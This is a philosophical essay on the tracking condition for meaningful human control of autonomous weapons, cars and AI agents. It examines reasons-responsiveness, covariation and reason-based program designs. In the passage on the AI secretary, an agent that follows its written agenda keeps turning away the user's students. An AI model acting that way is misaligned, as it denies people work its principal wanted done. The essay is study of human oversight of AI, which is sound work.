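# Can a machine track human reasons? Objections to the tracking condition for meaningful human control

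## What does it mean to say that a machine tracks human reasons?

Meaningful human control is human control over an autonomous system that suffices to keep humans morally responsible for what the system does. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, and philosophers have since applied it to automated cars and other machines. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives an influential account with two conditions. The tracking condition requires that a system's behaviour respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts. The tracing condition requires that at least one human involved in designing or using the system understand both the system and their own responsibility for it. The objections that follow concern the tracking condition, and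 most of them depend on details of its formulation.

The phrase "meaningful human control" began as a criticism of the weaker phrase "human control". British ministers had promised parliament that weapons would always operate under "human control", but a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note said that an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire based on its own sensors, without consulting a human, so long as it applied the laws of war correctly. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, contrasted the promise with this doctrine. A human always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so requiring "human control" rules out almost nothing. Article 36 asked for meaningful human control over each individual attack: adequate information for the operator, a positive human action to start the attack, and people who are accountable for the outcome.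 The word "meaningful" caught on before anyone had defined it. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), records that some people took control to mean an operator's decision on every target, while others thought that sound design could supply it. Roff and Richard Moyes's briefing paper *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016) treated "meaningful" mainly as a sign that the concept still needed a definition. States have not settled the matter. In November 2026, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), they failed to agree on treaty negotiations and gave a group of experts two years to draft an instrument, while the Red Cross repeated its call for "meaningful human control".

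### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven looked for their definition of meaningful human control in the philosophy of free will, where control has long meant whatever makes a person responsible for an action. They wanted control to require more than being present and having a causal influence. Someone who pushes a button by reflex when a light goes on is present and affects the outcome, but hardly controls it in a sense that would justify blame.

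The tracking condition draws on *Responsibility and Control* (1998) by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They are compatibilists, which means they think people can be responsible for what they do even if prior causes determine it. On their view, responsibility requires "guidance control". A person has guidance control over an action when it comes from a mechanism that is the person's own and that is moderately responsive to reasons. They use "mechanism" to mean the process that leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation.

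Fischer and Ravizza test whether the mechanism behind an action responds to reasons, rather than whether the whole person does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why with a story about the musician Frank Zappa. Frank plays the banjo because he wants to. A demon, Jerry Garcia, would manipulate him into playing if he wavered, but never has to step in. With Jerry there, Frank would keep playing whatever reasons anyone gave him to stop, so Frank himself is not responsive to reasons. Yet he seems to play freely. Fischer and Ravizza therefore look only at the process that actually produced the playing, and ask what it would have led to under other reasons if Jerry were absent. Frank would then have put the banjo down if Jimi Hendrix had asked for some guitar, so the process does respond to reasons.

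Reasons-responsiveness has two halves, receptivity (recognising a reason) and reactivity (acting on it). Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, spell out how much of each Fischer and Ravizza demand:

- *Regular receptivity.* There are possible situations in which the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise, the same kind of mechanism operates, and the agent recognises the reason. These situations must also form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons must be moral ones.
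- *Weak reactivity.* There is at least one possible situation in which the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise, the same kind of mechanism operates, and the agent recognises the reason and does otherwise *for that reason*.

Suppose someone buys a concert ticket for $50. She is receptive if she would have seen a price of $5 million as sufficient reason not to buy. But if she would not have seen $6 million as sufficient reason too, the pattern makes no sense and she fails the test. The test for reactivity is much less demanding because Fischer and Ravizza believe that a mechanism able to react to one reason can react to any. Someone can also be receptive to a reason without reacting to it. For example, an agoraphobic who sees a person in the street who needs help may fully recognise the reason to go out but be unable to act on it.

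Todd and Tognazzini think the test is too permissive. In their example, Tony recognises anyone's pain as a reason not to slap that person, unless the person is you. He passes the test because his receptivity is regular enough, since perfection isn't required, and he can act on the reasons he recognises. Yet when he slapped you, he could not have recognised the one reason that mattered, so it seems unfair to blame him. Similarly, a machine might respond well to most considerations but be unable to recognise the one that matters in a given case. The 2018 condition partly addresses this problem by requiring responsiveness to the reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.

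The remaining requirement is that the mechanism be the agent's own. For Fischer and Ravizza, a person makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it. She must believe, on suitable evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame her for them. For example, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin, knowing that the result is random, cannot later blame the coin for the outcome.

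### From knowledge to control

Fischer and Ravizza had in mind a process inside one human being, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven begin by proposing to treat an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people decide and act. They appeal to philosophers who argue that human thinking extends beyond the brain into tools and surroundings. If a commander acts through a drone, the drone is part of the process that one has to test for responsiveness to reasons.

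Next they restate the test itself, in terms they borrow from the theory of knowledge. In Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, a chapter abridged from Robert Nozick's book of 1981, the problem is what a true belief needs in order to be knowledge. Good justification is not enough. Suppose you are watching Federer play Nadal in the Wimbledon final and leave the room for a coffee. Rain stops play, and the BBC puts on last year's final, which Federer also won. You come back, see Federer serving for the match, switch off and conclude that he is this year's champion. Later the players return and he does win. Your belief is true and you had good grounds for it, but you did not know. Nozick proposed four conditions for a person S to know a proposition p:

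1. p is true.
2. S believes that p.
3. If p were not true, S would not believe that p.
4. If p were true, S would believe that p.

The Wimbledon viewer fails the third, because he would have held the same belief had Federer gone on to lose.

Conditions 3 and 4 are subjunctive conditionals, statements of what would happen if things were different. Roughly, such a conditional is true if its "then" part holds in all the possible situations most like the actual one in which its "if" part holds. Although the first two conditions already guarantee that p is true and that S believes it, the fourth excludes some beliefs that meet the first three. Suppose someone kills a dictator. The newspapers report the death, then falsely deny it, and everyone who meets the denial gives up the belief or stops being sure. One man happens to miss the denial and goes on believing the truth. He satisfies the first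 three conditions but fails the fourth, because in very similar situations he would have read the denial and lost his belief. Nozick says that a belief tracks the truth when both conditionals hold.

He also had to hold fixed the method by which S forms the belief. Suppose a grandmother sees her grandson and can tell that he is well. If he had been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her he was fine, so she would still have believed he was well. She knows he is well, though, because if he were ill and she *looked at him*, she would notice. The conditionals are therefore about what S would believe using the same method.

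The method is where the machine comes in. Let a military agent A use some method M, perhaps a sensor and its software, to find out whether children are present at a target. Restated for this case, the two conditionals of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven come to this:

- If no children were present and A used M to find out, M would not indicate that there were children.
- If children were present and A used M to find out, M would indicate that there were.

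A detector that always signalled "children" would satisfy only the second conditional, and one that never did would satisfy only the first, with far worse results. Since no real sensor is always right, the two philosophers allow for systems that work by probabilities and let people set a reliability threshold suited to the purpose. Where Nozick has a person believe something by way of a method, they write that M itself "would believe" that children are present. The example doesn't depend on this small change of wording, but the question of whether a device can do anything like believing arises again when the thing to be tracked is a reason.

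The tracking condition requires a "dual" relation. The system must make its users' beliefs follow the relevant facts, as in the example of the children, and it must also follow the moral reasons of the relevant humans and act on them. Under the second relation, the system would not perform an action if those reasons counted against it, and would perform it if they counted in favour. The two relations interact, because a change in the facts often changes the reasons. In the paper's illustration, the figures at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives, who might be a legitimate target, and the system should adjust to the new reasons this gives its users. Since the facts and the reasons change together in that illustration, isolating the second relation takes a case where only the reasons change. Suppose the scene stays the same, but a commander concludes that destroying a certain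 bridge no longer justifies any risk to the people living beside it. A system with perfect sensors that still bombed the bridge would track the facts but fail to track her reasons.

Under the tracking condition, a decision-making system is under meaningful human control only if it is "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", in a way that people can demonstrate and verify. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that any number of layers of software or hardware may stand between a person and the final effect. They therefore disagree with critics of autonomous weapons such as Peter Asaro, who insist that a human operator decide on each attack shortly before it happens. But they share the critics' low opinion of the weapons of 2018, which could not follow the reasoning about necessity, proportionality and the protection of civilians that the laws of war require. A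 weapon starting an attack unsupervised in a disorderly setting would therefore not have been under meaningful human control. They compare such a system to a person acting under a strong drug or a phobia, whose mind causes the behaviour without governing it rationally.

The 2018 paper's tracking condition leaves out part of Fischer and Ravizza's 1998 account, in which an agent *recognises* a reason and acts differently *for* that reason. Nozick's conditionals contain neither idea. They require only that one thing vary with another across a range of situations, as the mercury in a thermometer varies with the temperature of a room. The 2018 paper says that behaviour should "covary" with human reasons, but it still calls the relation responsiveness. Several of the objections depend on whether covariation can substitute for recognising a reason and acting on it.

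### Whose tracking, and whose reasons

Tracking is a property of a whole socio-technical system, meaning a machine together with the people, rules and institutions around it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this in a footnote with a cockpit fuel gauge that always shows ten per cent more fuel than the tank holds. The old crew know about the error and correct for it, so for them the gauge tracks the fuel. The same gauge does not track the fuel for a new crew whom nobody has warned. Similarly, an automated car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still come under meaningful human control if planners change its surroundings by giving it lanes that cyclists never enter.

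The system that has to respond to reasons includes human beings, who plainly can, and this gives the theory an answer to some critics. So the theory does not require a system to have any general capacity for moral understanding. But the more of the responding the humans do, the less anyone can learn about the machine from the fact that the condition is met, and it was the machine's independence that made a theory of control necessary in the first place.

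The definition requires only that the reasons be human, so they may belong to anyone in the chain. A system can disregard its operator and still meet the condition if it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of someone else, such as a designer, a programmer or a legislator. An automated car, for example, should obey the traffic rules set by a public authority, and perhaps some unwritten customs of the road, but not one driver's private reading of them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave which people and which of their reasons count to be decided case by case, in light of the system, the chain of command and the circumstances. They admit that this takes a moral judgement about the norms the system ought to follow, so two people could accept the condition, agree on every fact about a system's behaviour, and still disagree about whether it tracks the relevant reasons.

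Tracking is necessary for control but does not guarantee good behaviour. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict, uses it in an unlawful attack anyway, and gains the advantage she wanted. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that the weapon meets the tracking condition because it responds to her reasons, even though they are wrong, and to the features of the scene that she wants it to respond to. This verdict is sensible, since she meant to do what she did and would have an excuse if the theory implied that she was not in control. But it fits poorly with the wording of the condition, which refers to *relevant* *moral* reasons. Her wish to win, even by committing a war crime, is a reason only in the sense that it moved her to act, and it does not justify the act.

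The tracing condition adapts Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the mechanism be the agent's own. At least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must be in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may justly hold them accountable for it. The same person must meet both requirements. If the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that only the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven find a responsibility gap, because the system may cause harm for which no human can fairly be blamed. They present tracking and tracing as necessary conditions for control but do not argue that the two together are sufficient.

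Critics raise three objections to the tracking condition. The first is that "human moral reasons" is ambiguous. It may mean the motives people actually have or the considerations that really count for and against an act, and a system that follows one may go against the other. The second is that machines respond to reasons only in a metaphorical sense, because only an agent can recognise a consideration and act on it. The third is that a system's behaviour could vary with human reasons exactly as the condition requires without any human controlling it.

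## Can something that is not an agent respond to reasons?

The comparisons that tracking theorists use give some support to the charge that machines respond to reasons only metaphorically. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain tracking with a thermometer and with a tracker fund, an investment fund that holds the shares in a stock-market index and so rises and falls with it. Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues use the thermometer again in later work on how engineers can design for meaningful human control. Neither a thermometer nor a fund recognises anything as a reason. People may have excellent reasons for changing an index, but the fund receives only a new list of companies and their weights. It sells the shares of a company dropped from the index whether that company has merged with a rival or falsified its accounts, and it would keep the shares of a company that everyone knew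 to be fraudulent if the index kept it.

The 2018 paper uses both comparisons to explain how a *belief* can track the world, and they work well enough for that purpose. The problem arises when the two philosophers apply "track" to the relation between a system's behaviour and human moral reasons. Heat can push mercury up a tube, but it is much less obvious how a reason, which is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something, could move a thing that does not understand it.

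### Three ways to slow down near a school

Suppose a car slows from 50 to 30 kilometres per hour as it passes a school at eight in the morning. Children may run into the road, which is a good reason to slow down. The car's behaviour could be related to that reason in at least three ways.

A car that slows outside a school may merely *accord with* the reason to slow there. Perhaps it slows because of a sharp bend in the road, and would do the same if the school had closed years ago. Such a car fails the tracking condition, because its behaviour would not change if that reason disappeared.

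Alternatively, the car may slow down because of *a signal that stands for the reason*. Suppose the car's map marks the street as a school zone from eight to nine on weekdays, and the software lowers the speed whenever the mark is active. The council created the zone because of the children, so without the school there would be no mark and the car would have kept to 50. The subjunctive conditionals hold across a fair range of situations. They fail on the Saturday of the school fair, when the pavement is full of children but the mark is inactive, and on public holidays, when the car slows down although the school is empty. Engineers can make the signal fit the reason more closely, for example with a camera that detects children, but the detection of a child still triggers the brakes in the same way as the mark on the map did.

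Finally, a driver may *act for* the reason. A woman driving past the school slows down because children may run out, and she takes this to count in favour of driving slowly. She would also slow down for the fair. She would see that the same consideration counts against startling a child on a bicycle with her horn, and that a badly injured passenger gives her a reason to hurry. If someone asked why she slowed down, she could give her reason.

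*Do Robots Act for Reasons?* draws the same distinction by separating the reasons *why* someone acts from the reasons *for which* they act. If a man misses a lecture because he overslept, his oversleeping explains his absence, but it is not a consideration he acted on. If he goes to the doctor because he keeps oversleeping, he is acting on that consideration. There are always reasons why a robot behaves as it does. Its programming explains why a certain input leads to a certain output, and its surroundings explain why the input arrived when it did. The map and the software explain the car's braking in this way, without reference to any consideration the car acted on.

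Human cases are less clear-cut than the example suggests. An experienced driver may brake for a child without thinking first, and most people would still say that she braked for a reason. *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* describes similar behaviour, which uses information intelligently to serve a purpose although the agent need not be aware of any reason as a reason. The agent cares only about the outcome, and the apparent concern with rationality is "entirely nature's doing". When someone acts for a reason in the full sense, her awareness of it as a reason helps cause her to act. The school-zone car is a little like the unreflective agent, with engineers in the place of nature, but nothing suggests that the car cares even about the outcome.

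### Too demanding or too easy

These distinctions create a dilemma for the tracking condition. Suppose that "responsive to human moral reasons" means the same for a machine as for a person. Fischer and Ravizza require both receptivity and reactivity, so the machine would have to recognise considerations as reasons and act for them. If Baker (1981) is right in *Why Computers Can't Act* that computers cannot act, no machine could meet this requirement. If some machine could meet it, that machine would have much of the capacity that makes people responsible for what they do. But people sought a theory of human control because they assumed that the machine could not answer for its own conduct. Someone using a machine that grasped moral reasons for itself would be more like an officer with a subordinate than a driver with a car.

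If the phrase instead means only that the system's behaviour covaries with human reasons, then a thermostat meets the condition. Suppose a woman sets hers to 21 degrees because her elderly father is staying with her and would fall ill in a colder flat, which is surely a moral reason. If he were not staying, she would have set it to 17 and the heating would have run less. The heating varies with her reason, although the thermostat contains only a switch that closes when the room gets too cold.

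Defenders of the condition can accept this result, because the woman does control the heating and a theory of control should count it as controlled. But the heating varies with her reasons only because she turns the dial when they change. Suppose she goes away for a week and her father decides to go home early. She no longer has a reason to heat the flat, but the thermostat stays at 21, the temperature she chose earlier, because she is not there to change it.

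Even bare covariation is a demanding standard for autonomous cars and weapons, because their behaviour has to change in the right way across a great many situations without human intervention. The second reading is therefore less trivial than the thermostat example suggests. But it doesn't distinguish responding to reasons from having enough causes connected in the right way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven need that distinction, because they compare a system that fails the condition to a drugged person, who lacks rational control. More extensive covariation makes a system more reliable, but it doesn't explain what makes the control rational.

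### Killing for the right reasons

Three philosophers had argued against the literal reading before the tracking condition existed. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raise two objections to autonomous weapons. One is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules that a computer could follow. The other supposes that engineers overcome this problem and build a weapon that makes moral decisions as well as a human soldier. It runs roughly as follows:

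1. Whoever decides to kill someone in war ought to do so for the right reasons.
2. An autonomous weapon decides whom to kill, but it cannot act for reasons, and so cannot act for the right ones.
3. There is therefore a serious moral objection to deploying it, even if it picks exactly the targets that a good soldier would pick.

The first premise gets its appeal from cases about soldiers. One soldier is a sociopath who follows every rule of war but is unmoved by the considerations behind the rules. Another is a racist who enlists for the chance to kill people he hates but happens to meet only lawful targets. Most people would be uneasy about an army that chose to send such men, and Purves and colleagues think that deploying an autonomous weapon is like sending the sociopath. They also draw on the just war tradition, which requires a war to have a right intention as well as a just cause, and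 they extend the requirement of right intention to individual combatants.

Purves and colleagues base the second premise on two accounts of acting for a reason. On the first, which goes back to Donald Davidson, a person acts for a reason when a suitable belief and desire cause the action. On the second, she acts for a reason when she takes some consideration to count in favour of the action. T. M. Scanlon understands this "taking" as an attitude much like a belief. Purves and colleagues hold that artificial intelligence has no beliefs or desires and cannot take anything to be a reason, so they do not have to choose between the accounts.

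Purves and colleagues conclude only that there is always an objection to such weapons, which other considerations may outweigh. If the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do, it might be right to use them. They also accept the odd consequence that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would be open to an objection that an ordinary mine is not, because only the first chooses whom to kill. They add that such a mine might still be better overall, since it would spare civilians.

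Critics have attacked the first premise by comparing the weapon with real soldiers, who sometimes kill out of fear or hatred. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) defends the view that a weapon incapable of acting for the wrong reason is morally preferable to troops who will probably, though not certainly, act for the right one. The troops' reasons would be grounds for preferring them only if we idealised the troops. Motives also may not affect whether an act is permissible. There is something badly wrong with the racist soldier, but it does not follow that he wrongs the lawful targets he shoots. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, likewise concludes that the argument is unsound.

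The second premise depends on what kind of machine is meant. Purves and colleagues had narrow systems in mind, which could select targets but could not play chess or pass for human in a conversation. It is easy to deny that such a system has beliefs, but the denial needs more argument when the system is built around a language model that can list the considerations for and against an attack on request. Functionalists, who think a belief is a state that plays the right role in producing behaviour, have no general ground for denying beliefs to every machine. Purves and colleagues cite well-known counterexamples from Ned Block and others against the idea of an artificial mind. Many philosophers of mind take these to be conclusive, but functionalists have never accepted them.

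The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* takes a more practical approach. Military robots that have to distinguish combatants from civilians will sometimes make mistakes, so it would be useful if they could interpret people's blame and respond to it appropriately. People expect someone who responds to reasons to change their conduct in response to blame, among other things. Engineers might be able to build this ability into a robot without first settling whether it has a mind.

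Much of this dispute can stay open when the question is about control. Purves and colleagues ask whether it is right to let a machine kill, and a machine's conduct can be wrong while a human is fully in control of it. In a later paper, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins argue that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other human beings, and that artificial agents cannot understand the value of human life. A commander with perfect control over a weapon could still wrong its targets in this way. A tracking theorist can therefore grant that machines never act for reasons, but she then cannot take "responsive to reasons" literally when she applies it to the machine.

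### What remains when people step back

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that tracking is a property of the whole socio-technical system, so the people in it can recognise the reasons. In the school example, the councillors recognised the danger to the children, and the car only has to carry out what they decided. Much ordinary technology works like this. Lift doors reopen when they meet a hand because a designer saw a reason not to crush people's hands, and we don't expect the doors to understand that reason.

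But once the system is running without people, their recognition of reasons can affect it only through decisions they have already made. This is enough for the lift, since a designer can foresee nearly everything that might come between two doors, but not for the car on the day of the fair. The councillors would have seen the reason to slow down, but nobody asked them, and what they recognised about weekday mornings is no help on a Saturday. The answer succeeds wherever people have foreseen the situation or are at hand to notice it. A machine's autonomy matters most in the remaining situations, but there nobody recognises the reasons, and the car behaves well only if its stored signals happen to be good substitutes for them.

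Another reply is to treat "tracking" as a term of art. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) call the notion "technical" in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. On their reading, a system tracks a reason exactly when it would behave differently if the reason were different. Physicists speak of an electron's spin without implying that anything rotates. On this view, it is likewise beside the point to object that a machine does not *really* respond to reasons.

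Baum and colleagues illustrate the idea with an AI secretary that handles mail for a woman who leads a research group. It deals with dozens of items an hour, so she cannot approve each one. Instead, she writes a "normative agenda" that sets out the secretary's purposes, the limits on what it may do, the considerations it should weigh and when it must hand a matter back to her. The secretary tracks the agenda if its behaviour changes when the agenda changes. She periodically reviews what it has done and revises the agenda.

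This definition removes the metaphor, but only by accepting the reading on which a thermostat satisfies the tracking condition. Human understanding then has to come in somewhere else, and Baum and colleagues make clear how much of it is needed. A manager can ask a human assistant "do you see why this matters" and get an answer, and the assistant has learned much from training and working life that nobody wrote down. They think a manager can't rely on any of this with an AI agent.

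In one of their cases, the secretary declines meetings one at a time, each for a defensible reason. Over a week, the refusals fall mostly on students who want supervision, because they tend to ask at short notice and their requests clash with older commitments. The woman cares a great deal about mentoring but had not put it in the agenda. If she never looked at the pattern, the secretary would keep turning her students away while tracking the agenda perfectly.

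Baum and colleagues also require something that the technical notion of tracking cannot express. They want the agenda stored in a form that preserves the structure of reasons, so that one consideration can outweigh or cancel another. A mechanism that reduces the agenda to a closed list of rules does not meet this requirement, even if it handles every case correctly. But two mechanisms that would behave alike in every possible case track exactly the same things in the technical sense. The difference between following rules and following reasons evidently matters to Baum and colleagues, but they leave the definition of tracking unchanged. They treat preserving the structure of reasons as a separate requirement, meant to help the person who has to revise the agenda.

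A more ambitious reply denies that agency is all or nothing. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, cite recent work that divides agency into goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. A thermostat has almost none of these, while the AI secretary pursues goals and makes plans. Perhaps a machine can respond to reasons to some degree, and the word "agent" in the original objection is too coarse.

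This is the only reply that credits the machine itself with something that would remain if the people were gone. But a machine could score highly on these dimensions and still lack the disputed capacity. A chess program plans further ahead than any human being but is no closer to recognizing a reason to let a child win. Also, the more a machine weighed moral considerations for itself, the harder it would be to say that people controlled it through *their* reasons, which brings back the difficulty with the literal reading.

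It is also hard to tell whether a machine can respond to reasons at all. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023) proposes a behavioural test. If an agent helps others for moral reasons, having to give up more to help should deter it less than a similar increase would deter it from a morally indifferent activity. The researchers ran only the helping half of the test on a set of trained programs. They drew no conclusion about moral cognition, since the programs might have been inflexible about everything. They also thought the programs would be unlikely to behave differently if the one in need of help were absent. If the programs would behave the same, their helping only accorded with a reason and was not a response to it.

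### Programs with reasons written into them

Some computer scientists have tried to give machines an explicit way of handling reasons. They call any program that selects actions an "agent", which leaves the philosophical question open. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) starts from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In the paper's example, a small grid world, the program has to deliver a package as fast as possible across a narrow bridge between two shores. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the program pulls them out. The program will also push a person off the bridge if it moves onto that person's square.

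A reason enters this design as a label on the current situation, such as "a person is drowning", together with a rule that leads from the label to a type of action. The rules come from John Horty's logic of reasons, in which they are *defaults*: each holds unless something defeats it. Two of them matter here:

- **Wait rule:** if a person is on the bridge, wait.
- **Rescue rule:** if a person is drowning, rescue them.

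The program also stores a ranking of its rules. In each situation it looks for a set of rules that an ideal reasoner could act on together, which Horty calls a proper scenario. A rule belongs to such a set if its "if" part is true, the rest of the set does not contradict it, and no higher-ranked rule with a true "if" part defeats it. The program then blocks every move that does not fit the resulting obligations and chooses among the rest.

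Suppose that someone is drowning and someone else is blocking the bridge. The program cannot both wait and go to the rescue. If it has not yet ranked the rules, there are two proper scenarios, one containing only the wait rule and the other only the rescue rule, and it picks one at random. If it picks the wait rule, it rules out the step towards the drowning person and stays on its own side. Afterwards a "moral judge", who may be a human observer, reports that it should have carried out a rescue because a person was drowning. The program checks that it has the rescue rule and ranks it above the wait rule. The next time this happens, there is only one proper scenario, and the program goes to the rescue. If it had lacked the rescue rule, it would have added it in response to the same report.

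Baum and colleagues presented the design without testing it. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built a prototype and ran it in simulated versions of the bridge world, with a module of fixed rules as the judge. The prototype learned its rules and their ranking from the judge's feedback, and it acted in line with the obligations it derived from them. Dargasz also compared it with a popular method that gives a program extra rewards for moral behaviour, and found the results promising. The experiments also revealed weaknesses, and Dargasz acknowledges that the design neglects consequences and their probabilities. The program might therefore rank rescuing above not pushing people off the bridge, however unlikely the rescue is to succeed.

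GRACE, a design Jahn and colleagues published in 2026, wraps the same kind of reasoning around an existing AI system. A moral module works out which types of action are permissible, the original system chooses among them, and a guard blocks any action that isn't one of those types. Their example is a therapy assistant based on a language model. At first it has one rule for protecting sensitive data and another for following the patient's wishes. A patient writes that she is going to the park and will hurt herself. Her location is sensitive, so the moral module requires the assistant to protect it, and the assistant does nothing. A human adviser objects that it should have reported the danger, and the module adds a rule to report such dangers and ranks it above the data rule.

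In the next case the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene. The module has no ranking between reporting the danger and respecting her wish, so it permits both and leaves the choice to the language model. That model may estimate how serious the risk is and whether help would arrive in time. But Jahn and colleagues introduced a separate moral module because the grounds for a neural network's decisions are so hard to inspect, and here the hardest weighing is still left to the network. They report two proof-of-concept implementations, one with reinforcement learning and one with language models, and leave systematic evaluation of the full design to later work.

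These programs are a real advance on the school-zone map. They can weigh one consideration against another, a stronger consideration can override a weaker one without deleting it, and anyone can look up the rule behind a decision, so comparing them to a thermostat would be unfair. On an account like Scanlon's, a stored rule even performs part of the function of taking something to be a reason, since it leads from the consideration to the action and gives way to a better reason.

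But in the bridge world, people supply the labels and the list of moves that count as carrying out a rescue. The woman who slowed down for the school fair had to notice for herself that something in the scene mattered, while in the 2024 design people have already done that for the program. Without the rescue rule, the program walks past a drowning person and doesn't detect any omission. Even with the rule, it has no reason to help someone trapped in a burning hut on the shore until a judge supplies one. Children need telling too, but a child who has learned to help people out of the water can usually work out what to do for someone in a burning hut.

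The builders of these systems do not claim to have answered the philosophical objection. Dargasz writes that artificial agents "lack genuine motives in the human sense", and instead uses a design that forces the program to comply with the obligations it derives. Jahn and colleagues take what they call an "as-if" approach to moral agency, without committing to the view that their systems are moral agents. If people leave, the running system can keep applying the reasons it has already learned, and it can keep learning from an automatic judge if someone has written the judge's rules beforehand.

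The quality of those reasons then depends on who supplied them. Baum and colleagues distinguish between an act supported by the program's own reasons and an act supported by the reasons that actually exist. A program trained by a callous judge could follow the judge's reasons faithfully and leave people to drown.

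## Does the system track people's motives or good reasons?

A program that has learned from a callous judge to leave people in the water tracks the judge's motives, since it would behave differently if he cared about different things, but it does not track good reasons, because a drowning person is a reason for a rescue whatever the judge thinks. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that the tracking condition is ambiguous because the "human moral reasons" a system must track could be either motives or good reasons. He thinks that most people who work with the condition have taken it to be about motives, but that it can only capture control if it is about good reasons.

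### Alida's umbrella

A motivating reason is the consideration for which someone acts, such as the one a driver gives when you ask why she is turning left. Veluwenkamp adopts Davidson's account, on which a motivating reason is a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, whether or not it moves anyone, and most philosophers think that such reasons are facts. If your grandmother is ill, her illness is a reason to visit her even if nobody has told you.

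In Veluwenkamp's example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If the day stays dry, she had a motive for taking the umbrella but no good reason. Her mistake, about the weather, is non-normative. She could also make a normative mistake, about what counts as a reason for what. Veluwenkamp suggests that she might fail to realise that rain is a reason to take an umbrella, but then she would have a good reason without a motive, which is the reverse of what he needs. In a better example, Alida would be right about the facts but wrong about their importance. She might take the umbrella so that she can drip water on the desk of a colleague who won the promotion she wanted.

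A military commander can make either mistake. She may wrongly believe that a house is full of soldiers, or she may know that it contains only the soldiers' families and think that this is a reason to bomb it.

Now imagine a machine by Alida's front door that hands her an umbrella on some mornings. It could track her reasons in either of two ways:

- *Tracking motives.* If Alida were not moved to take an umbrella, the machine would not hand her one. If she were, it would.
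- *Tracking good reasons.* If Alida had no good reason to take an umbrella, the machine would not hand her one. If she had, it would.

The machine needs information about Alida to track her motives and a weather forecast to track good reasons. On most mornings it would do the same thing in both cases, because Alida is usually right about the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) has an example in which motives and good reasons coincide by luck. A corrupt Chancellor introduces a tax on sugary drinks because it will help her husband's company, which sells low-sugar ones. The tax will also reduce obesity in children, which is a good reason for it. Suppose software sets the tax rate. If her husband's company started selling sugary drinks, software that tracked the Chancellor's motives would cut the tax, while software that tracked good reasons would leave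 it unchanged.

Veluwenkamp presents motives as mental states and good reasons as facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers now think that motivating reasons are mental states. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful, but he broods on her supposed infidelity, not on his own state of mind. Jonathan Dancy adds that people must be able to act for good reasons, which would be impossible if the reasons that move us were always mental states and good reasons were always facts. Veluwenkamp can accept all this and still maintain the charge of ambiguity, because what moved Othello did not count in favour of killing Desdemona, whatever kind of thing a reason is.

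### What tracking theorists call reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) use "reasons" for both motives and good reasons. They want a system to adapt to the morally relevant features of a situation, which they say include "both mental states of human agents and features of the external world". In their example of the young men with explosives, someone's moral reasons change when the facts change. In another example, a naval defence system mistook an enemy missile for a friendly one because allies used the same type. It failed to track the commanders' reason, "targeting enemy rockets", which is an aim.

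Later work leans towards motives. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) apply the condition to cars that people can drive themselves or switch to automatic, and they count intentions, plans, values and norms as reasons. They draw on philosophers of action such as Elizabeth Anscombe, who studied how intentions make sense of what people do. A car may steer right because the driver intends to leave the motorway, or because she wants an early night to work well the next day. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange such reasons by how closely they influence the system's behaviour. But such explanations work just as well when the driver's purpose is bad, as when a burglar's plans explain why his car turns into a street where the owners of a house are away.

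Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also discuss the Tesla driver who died in 2016 when his car, on Autopilot, hit a lorry that its sensors failed to recognise. The driver intended to let the car do the driving, but he also intended to arrive safely. They fault the design because the car could not respond to this more general intention. If tracking concerns good reasons, the fault is easier to describe, since the lorry was a reason to brake whatever the driver intended. The two accounts would lead to different judgements of the car if the driver wanted to crash. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio could reply that the car should also respond to other road users, who want to avoid accidents. But then the designers need a reason to prefer the other road users' wishes to the driver's, and the fact that people have those wishes is not such a reason.

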